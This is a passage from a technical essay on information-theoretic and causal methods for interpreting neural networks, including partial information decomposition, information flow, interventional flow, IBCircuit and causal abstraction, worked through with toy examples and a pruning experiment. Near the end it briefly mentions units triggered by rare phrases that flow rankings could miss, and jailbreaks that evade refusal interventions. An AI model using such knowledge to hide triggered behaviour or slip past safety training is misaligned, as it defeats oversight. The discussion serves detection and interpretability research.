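The concession affects the criterion itself. Suppose the product AB stays constant over time, while A is set by a new coin toss at each step. Whether AB is emergent then depends on how we divide the system into parts. If the parts are A and B, neither alone predicts the future of AB but together they determine it, so AB meets the criterion. If the parts are A and AB, the part AB predicts that future alone, so nothing is emergent. Riedl and Rosas also give a practical test. It takes the information a property of the whole system carries about its own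 future and subtracts the information each part carries about that future. The result is 1 bit if the parts are A and B, 0 if they are A and AB, and −1 if they are A + B and A − B. Riedl and Rosas would call the last result inconclusive, since redundancy can make the score negative.

Their example of a robust finding is the synergistic core in language models, which appeared for both attention heads and experts. But Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues didn't compare heads and experts in the same network, so the example is weaker support than it seems.

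#### Objections and replies

Riedl and Rosas answer four objections, including that simpler quantities such as mutual information would do. They reply that these quantities mix up synergy and redundancy. They don't insist on calculating PID and see its main value as a guide to what simpler tests measure. They accept O-information as a practical summary but argue that claims about emergence still need the distinction between synergy and redundancy.

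Some critics might prefer other frameworks for studying interactions, such as networks whose edges join more than two parts, or causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal variables to those of a simpler causal model. Riedl and Rosas reply that PID can label the structures these frameworks find, because none of them classifies an interaction as redundant or synergistic relative to a target. The last objection is that attention heads, AI agents and human teams are different phenomena. Riedl and Rosas answer that this is an empirical question that the success or failure of their predictions will settle.

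The replies are a reasonable defence of the vocabulary, but none of them explains how to choose the parts, and the reply about other frameworks nearly leaves that choice to others. This is a small problem for two of the three applications, because their parts are separate before any analysis begins. One involves a person and an AI, and the other involves ten AI agents that guess numbers which must add up to a hidden total. It is a bigger problem inside a neural network, where finding the parts is most of the work.

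### Could the measures choose the units?

We could turn the score into a search by trying many sets of axes and keeping the one where the information about the target is most nearly unique to one unit. In the rotated layer, a search with A as its target would find the direction for A, but it would find B only if we also gave it B as a target. We would therefore need a list of the features before searching, and with that list an ordinary linear probe would find the same directions more easily.

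A search without targets could look for axes that make the units independent. A + B and A − B share 1 bit, because one of them is zero exactly when the other isn't, while A and B share none. Among rotations, minimising this shared information recovers A and B, up to their order and sign. An information measure can therefore sometimes find units, and independent component analysis, an established statistical method, is based on this idea. But it needs strong assumptions. We have to rule out nonlinear mixing, because A and AB are independent too. The features also can't all be Gaussian with equal variance, because every rotation would then give independent units. Two axes can't separate three features in superposition, and related features such as "city" and "Paris" aren't independent in the first place. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that a sparse autoencoder's accurate reconstruction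 doesn't identify the features without further assumptions about how the features produced the activations.

Like correlation, PID can be useful even though a researcher has to supply the variables. Once the researcher has chosen the units, the target and the redundancy measure, PID gives a precise meaning to the claim that two units are redundant or synergistic. That makes it a candidate definition of an interaction, but it is circular as a definition of a feature, because the features have to be among the units or the targets before the calculation starts. We can't tell from the activations alone whether a network's own units are A and B or A + B and A − B, since both pairs contain the same information. To choose between them, we need evidence about which directions the later layers use.

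## Can an information measure tell which parts a network uses?

A neuron can carry information about a concept even if no later layer uses that information. Mutual information, V-information and PID can't detect this because they are *observational*, meaning they depend only on how often values occur together in recorded activations. Some researchers still use recordings but try to get closer to measuring use by tracing information about one variable from the input to the output. Others intervene on units and measure how much information the interventions send downstream.

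### Following a message through a network

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover wrote *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2020) to help neuroscientists trace a *message*, such as the identity of an object that someone sees, through brain recordings. Their model also covers artificial networks. In it, nodes send values to one another in steps, and each node computes what it sends from what it has received and any random noise of its own. The message M enters at the first step. Venkatesh and colleagues avoid interventions because neuroscientists often lack the control over the system that interventions require.

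They want to define flow so that if no connection carries flow about M at some step, none carries any at later steps.

Two connections can carry information about M together even when neither does alone, so it isn't enough to define flow as positive mutual information between a single connection's value and M. Suppose M and Z are independent fair bits, and one node sends M XOR Z while another sends Z. Neither value alone reveals anything about M, so by this definition neither connection carries flow. But a node that receives both values can recover M by taking their XOR and send it on, so its output carries flow although its inputs did not.

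Conditioning on one other connection solves this case, since M XOR Z has 1 bit of information about M once Z is known. This fails if the network uses two coins and sends M XOR Z₁ XOR Z₂, Z₁, and Z₂ over separate connections, because any two of these values give no information about M. Conditioning on all the other connections fails if the network sends M XOR Z twice and Z twice, because each value has a copy among the others and so adds no information.

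Venkatesh and colleagues therefore allow any set of other connections. In terms of units, a unit X carries flow about M if there is at least one set S of other units in the same layer, possibly empty, for which

I(M;X|S) > 0.

They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on information atoms. A unit carries flow exactly when it has information about M by itself or has synergistic information about M together with some set of other units. The equivalence holds for any redundancy measure, as long as no atom is negative.

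Their main theorem is that if the output depends on M, at least one path from the input to the output has flow on every connection. The proof uses the fact that if no connection at some step carries flow, the values at that step together have no information about M. By the data processing inequality, later steps can't regain it. Venkatesh and colleagues extend this argument to any boundary that separates the input from the output, including boundaries that cross several steps.

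This suggests defining a circuit as all the connections that carry flow about M. Such a circuit always connects the input to the output, whereas selecting connections by ordinary mutual information can leave a gap in the circuit wherever the network uses an XOR code. In a transformer, the residual stream would have to count as a connection, because it carries information past each attention head and MLP.

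The main problem with this circuit is that it can include too much. In the first XOR example, Z carries flow about M even though the node that produced it never received anything related to M. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an *orphan*. They argue that no observational definition can exclude Z while including M XOR Z, because swapping the two values would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

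In an ordinary network the excess would be much worse. Almost any neuron can identify the input at full precision, so nearly every connection carries flow and the circuit includes most of the network. Even if a researcher limits the resolution, the number of possible sets S doubles with each extra neuron. A neuron in a layer of six has 32 sets to check, but a neuron in a layer of 4,096 has too many to check.

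### Can flow predict the effect of removing a connection?

In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021), Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues tested whether a connection with more information flow matters more to the output. They began with two counterexamples.

In the first, a neuron has a large amount of information about M, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Removing it changes nothing.

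The second involves a gate. Suppose M is a fair bit, and a neuron W is equally likely to be 0 or −2, independently of M. The next layer computes ReLU(M + W), which equals M when W is 0 and is always 0 when W is −2. W carries no flow about M, even when we condition on the rest of its layer. The output has 0.311 bits of information about M, as in the AND gate. If we remove W, the output always equals M and has the whole bit. A unit with no flow about M can therefore control how much information the output has about M.

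These examples show that flow can't predict the effects of interventions in general, so the question was how often it does in practice.

#### The pruning experiments

In classifiers trained on biased data, Venkatesh and colleagues measured information flow about the correct label, which the network needs, and about a protected attribute such as sex, which it should ignore. To turn the yes-or-no definition into an amount, they took the largest value of I(M;X|S) over all sets S. A neuron's outgoing connections all carry the same activation, so the researchers multiplied this amount by the absolute value of each connection's weight, a step they describe as a heuristic.

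They estimated information mostly from the accuracy of separate classifiers that predict M from the activations. When M is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a classifier with accuracy a implies at least 1 − h(a) bits, where h(a) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability a. An accuracy of 80% implies at least 0.28 bits. They estimated the conditional information as the difference between two of these lower bounds, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

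All four networks were very small. The first had one hidden layer of three neurons and learned from synthetic data. Two others learned from census data on income, with sex as the protected attribute. One of these had the same design as the first network, and the other had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The fourth network had five hidden layers of six neurons each and learned to separate the digits 4 and 9 from 5 and 8, with odd or even as the protected attribute. Each network was trained from 100 random starting points.

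They then removed one connection at a time. The table gives the correlation between the flow on a connection and the fall in accuracy or bias when that connection was removed. Bias here means how much the output reveals about the attribute. A correlation of 1 would mean that the fall was an increasing linear function of the flow. For the digit network, the first connections are those leaving the first hidden layer.

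| Network | Label flow, first connections | Label flow, last connections | Attribute flow, first connections | Attribute flow, last connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Census, one hidden layer | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Census, two hidden layers | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Digits | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

Information flow was moderately good at predicting the effect of removing a connection in the early layers of the smallest networks, but nearly useless in the digit network. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing any single connection has little effect in a larger network. In the last layer, the two output neurons duplicate each other, so removing a connection to one leaves the other intact.

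The correlations also don't show how much the information estimates contribute. The flow includes the connection's weight, so it would correlate somewhat with the effect of removal even if the estimates were noise. Comparing these correlations with those for the weights alone would show what the estimates add.

A second experiment is more convincing because it selected whole neurons by the ratio of attribute flow to label flow, without using the weights. Gradually shrinking the outputs of the neurons with the highest ratios reduced bias faster than accuracy. On the synthetic data, pruning by this kind of ratio lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. On the smaller census network, random pruning gave results between those of pruning at the highest ratios and pruning at the lowest. So flow can help choose which units to test first, at least in networks this small.

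### Calculating information from interventions

Recordings sometimes can't settle the question even in principle. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, give an example in which two units, X and Y, are copies of the same fair bit, and a third unit Z depends on them in one of two ways:

- Z copies X and ignores Y.
- Z copies X when X and Y agree, and is a coin toss when they differ.

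X and Y always agree on real inputs, so both mechanisms produce the same recordings. Any observational measure must give them the same score.

Ay and Polani's solution uses the *do-operator* from causal inference. The ordinary conditional probability p(z|x) is the probability of z among the inputs on which X happens to be x. The interventional probability p(z|do(x)) is the probability of z when a researcher sets X to x, regardless of what the earlier layers computed. They define the information flow from X to Z as

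I(X → Z) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_z p(z|do(x)) log₂ [ p(z|do(x)) / Σₓ′ p(x′) p(z|do(x′)) ].

The information flow from X to Z is the mutual information between them when a researcher sets X at random, with its usual frequencies but independently of the input. If X and Z are linked only because both depend on something earlier, the flow is zero. In the example, X and Y share 1 bit of mutual information, but the flow is zero in both directions.

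In the conditional version, I(X → Z|do(Y)), the researcher sets Y as well. Under the first mechanism, the flow is 1 bit. Under the second, if we hold Y at 0, Z is 0 when we set X to 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when we set X to 1. These are the same probabilities as for the AND gate, so the flow is again 0.311 bits. The flow is the same if we hold Y at 1.

Interventional flow also handles the two pruning counterexamples correctly. A neuron with zero outgoing weights has no flow to the output, however much information it carries about the message. The gate W does have flow to the output, because setting it changes what the output can be. However, interventional flow measures how far X controls Z without identifying what the information is about, whereas Venkatesh and colleagues' definition traces a particular message.

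The resolution problem remains. If Z is the exact sum of X and other activations, X may be recoverable from Z to the last decimal place, even when changing X barely affects the network's behaviour. The problem is smaller when the target has only a few possible values, such as a classifier's output label.

### Dividing a network into modules

Some researchers have proposed using interventional mutual information to find *modules*, which are groups of units that exchange more information with each other than with the rest of the network.

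Ordinary mutual information isn't suitable for telling which parts a network uses. Suppose one set of neurons counts the ducks in an image, and a separate set counts the shadows. If ducks cast many of the shadows in the training images, the two counts rise and fall together, so the two sets have high mutual information even though neither sends anything to the other.

Conditioning on the image removes this shared information. But in a deterministic network the image fixes every activation, so the conditional mutual information is zero even between neurons that communicate.

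An intervention gives the right answer. If we give the duck neurons values they had on other images, the shadow neurons don't respond, so the flow between the two sets is zero and each set can be a module.

To find modules in an unfamiliar network, a researcher would look for the division with the least flow between its parts and compare that flow with the average over other divisions. Even 20 units can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways, so the search would have to rely on sampling and shortcuts. It would also need suitable units. If the neurons are polysemantic, the real modules may be sets of directions that no grouping of neurons can separate.

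The proposal did not specify which values to give the units or how often to use each value. The first suggestion was to give each unit its values as often as they usually occur, but independently of the input, as Ay and Polani do.

### The answer depends on the intervention

The information flow from one neuron to another depends heavily on how often the first one fires. If a neuron fires on 1% of inputs and fully controls whether a second neuron fires, the flow between them is 0.08 bits. If we make the first neuron fire half the time, the flow rises to 1 bit, although the mechanism is the same.

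Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrate this with a lottery. Winning has a large effect on how much a person spends, but hardly anyone wins, so the variable "won or didn't win" has almost no entropy, and the flow from it to spending is close to zero. Schamberg and colleagues distinguish the effect of winning the lottery from the effect of the lottery on spending in general, and define information measures for particular values of a cause.

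This distinction matters for safety research because a researcher who ranked units by average flow could easily miss one that activates only on a rare trigger phrase and then changes the model's behaviour completely. Such a unit would have very little flow on ordinary text.

The result also depends on what else the researcher holds fixed. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a unit that is the XOR of two fair coins. If we set the first coin and let the second vary, the flow from the first coin to the unit is zero. If we also set the second coin, the flow is 1 bit, so we still need to consider units together when we intervene.

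Janzing and colleagues also discuss an older measure that cuts a connection instead of setting a unit. The receiving unit gets a random value drawn with the sending unit's usual frequencies, while the sending unit keeps its real value. The strength of the connection is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's joint distributions before and after the cut. In Ay and Polani's second mechanism, cutting the connection from X to Z leaves Z correct three-quarters of the time, which gives a strength of log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. The conditional information flow for the same mechanism is 0.311 bits.

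Their own measure, *intrinsic causal contribution*, attributes to a unit only the uncertainty that the unit itself adds. If one delayed train makes a second train late, only any further delay is attributed to the second. In a deterministic network, this measure would attribute all the uncertainty in the output to the input, since hidden units add no randomness. This is reasonable for tracing where the information came from, but it doesn't show which hidden units the network uses. Janzing and colleagues conclude that there are good reasons for different measures of causal influence to coexist, because they address different questions. A researcher who reports a flow in bits therefore has to say which intervention it refers to.

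### Finding circuits with an information bottleneck

Testing units one at a time can miss the way they work together, and testing every combination is impossible. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, instead use the information bottleneck to choose all the parts of a circuit at once. Their objective is to minimise

−I(Y;C) + β I(G;C),

where Y is the model's output, G is the full network and C is the circuit. The circuit should keep enough information to reproduce the output and as little as possible about everything else in the network.

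The method gives each attention head a gate λ between 0 and 1. It replaces the head's activation h with

λh + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the head's usual activations. At λ = 1 the head is intact, and at λ = 0 it sends only noise. If h is itself Gaussian, each number in the head's output carries

½ log₂[1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²]

bits about the original value. This is half a bit at λ = 0.5 and about 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9.

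Training adjusts all the gates together while the model's weights stay fixed. The loss combines the divergence between the predictions of the original model and those of the noisy one with a penalty that pushes the gates towards noise. After training, the heads with the largest gates form the circuit, up to a number the researcher chooses. A second version places a separate gate on each connection, so a head can send a clean signal to one component and noise to another.

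Bian and colleagues contrast IBCircuit with *activation patching*, in which a researcher replaces activations with those from an altered prompt. Patching usually requires a new kind of altered prompt for each task, while IBCircuit's noise requires only the average behaviour of each head.

Bian and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2, an older language model, with two tasks from earlier circuit studies. In the first, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary". In the second, it reads that a war began in 1741 and has to complete the year it ended, "17…", with a number above 41. They report that their circuits were smaller and reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully than those of recent competing methods.

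Because the noise is an intervention, this use of the bottleneck comes much closer to measuring use than plotting layers on the information plane does. The method can replace a head with pure noise if the head has no effect on the output, but it keeps a gating head's signal clean because noise there would disrupt the output. However, the method may drop one of two duplicate heads, as the distributed bottleneck may do with copied inputs, so a faithful circuit can omit a backup head that works in the full model.

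The objective is less closely tied to mutual information than it appears. Bian and colleagues justify the first part of the loss with a lower bound on I(Y;C) that equals minus the sum of a divergence and an entropy. Neither term can be negative, so the bound is never above zero, and it holds for any circuit because mutual information is never below zero. The loss is still a sensible measure of how well the circuit imitates the model, but it doesn't measure how many bits of information the circuit has about the output.

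### Redundancy and synergy under intervention

PID's formulas contain only probabilities, so they also apply to the probabilities an intervention produces. This gives a simple causal version of the decomposition, in which we set two units to random values instead of recording them on real inputs, then decompose their information about a later unit.

Suppose X and Y are again copies of a fair bit, and Z matches them on every real input. An observational decomposition gives 1 redundant bit, whatever mechanism produces Z. The table shows three possible mechanisms and the atoms we get when we set X and Y with two independent coin tosses and measure redundancy by minimum mutual information. The last column shows what happens on real inputs if we fix X at 0.

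| How the network computes Z | Redundant | Unique to X | Synergistic | Z with X fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies X | 0 | 1 | 0 | Always 0 |
| X AND Y | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | Always 0 |
| X OR Y | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | Still correct |

The interventional atoms show that the first mechanism doesn't use Y, which the recordings couldn't show. They also show that the other two mechanisms combine their inputs.

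However, AND and OR have the same atoms, even though only the OR mechanism still works when X goes silent. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on all three units turns one mechanism into the other, and relabeling doesn't change the atoms. If we fixed X at 1 instead, only the AND mechanism would still work. Whether Y is a working backup for X therefore depends on how X fails, so a researcher has to test the relevant kind of failure directly.

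X and Y never differ on real inputs, so half of the random settings put the network in a state it never normally reaches. The atoms then describe what the mechanism could do, including behaviour that never affected the training loss. Keeping only natural combinations would avoid this problem, but would also make the three mechanisms indistinguishable again.

### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

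*Causal abstraction*, the approach behind the proposal by Geiger and colleagues mentioned at the start, defines a mechanism without measuring information. A researcher writes down a simple model with named variables and proposes which part of the network stores each one. The researcher tests this with an *interchange intervention*, which runs the network on one input but replaces the chosen part's value with its value on a second input, then makes the same replacement in the simple model. If the two outputs match for every pair of inputs, the simple model accurately describes the network at that level of detail.

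We can apply this to the two neurons that hold A + B and A − B, where A and B are each 1 or −1. Suppose the network outputs the product AB, which it computes by squaring both neurons' values, subtracting the second square from the first, and dividing by 4. The simple model stores A and B and multiplies them.

On an input with A = 1 and B = 1, the neurons hold 2 and 0. On a second input with A = −1 and B = 1, they hold 0 and −2. If we run the simple model on the first input but replace A with its value from the second, it outputs −1. One hypothesis is that the first neuron stores A. Replacing that neuron's value in the same way gives 0 and 0, and the network outputs 0 instead of −1, so the hypothesis fails. Another hypothesis is that A is stored along a direction, the average of the two neurons. Replacing only that average gives 0 and −2, and the network outputs −1, as predicted.

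The test also shows that the network needs both neurons, although PID's 1 bit of redundancy about AB could suggest that each is a backup for the other. If we set the first neuron to 0, the network outputs 0 instead of 1 on every input where A and B agree. The bit is redundant in the sense that an observer could decode it from either neuron.

Interventions still don't identify a unique set of units. A model whose variables are A + B and A − B, and whose output is a quarter of the difference of their squares, passes every interchange test too. We would probably prefer the model with A and B because it is simpler, but simplicity isn't part of the test. If we also allow nonlinear ways of storing a variable, a model with A and AB passes as well. Researchers therefore have to restrict how a network may store a variable, much as they have to choose a family of readers for V-information.

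Joshi and colleagues warn against a similar overstatement in circuit research. If removing a circuit changes a model's behaviour on the tested prompts, that is evidence that the circuit affects the behaviour on those prompts, but it doesn't show that the behaviour arises only there. An intervention that makes a model refuse more often, for example, may still fail on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around the model's safety training.

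Information measures can add detail to causal tests. An interchange test can show that a simple model fails on some inputs. Interventional flow measures how strongly each unit controls the output, on a scale that allows a neuron to be compared with an attention head. Interventional atoms can then indicate whether two units act separately or in combination, which a list of important units does not show.

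Interventional flow, like the mutual information between a neuron and a concept, doesn't show the direction of an effect. A unit that makes a network refuse a request can have the same flow to the network's decision as one that makes it comply. A causal model would show which unit to switch on to make the network refuse.
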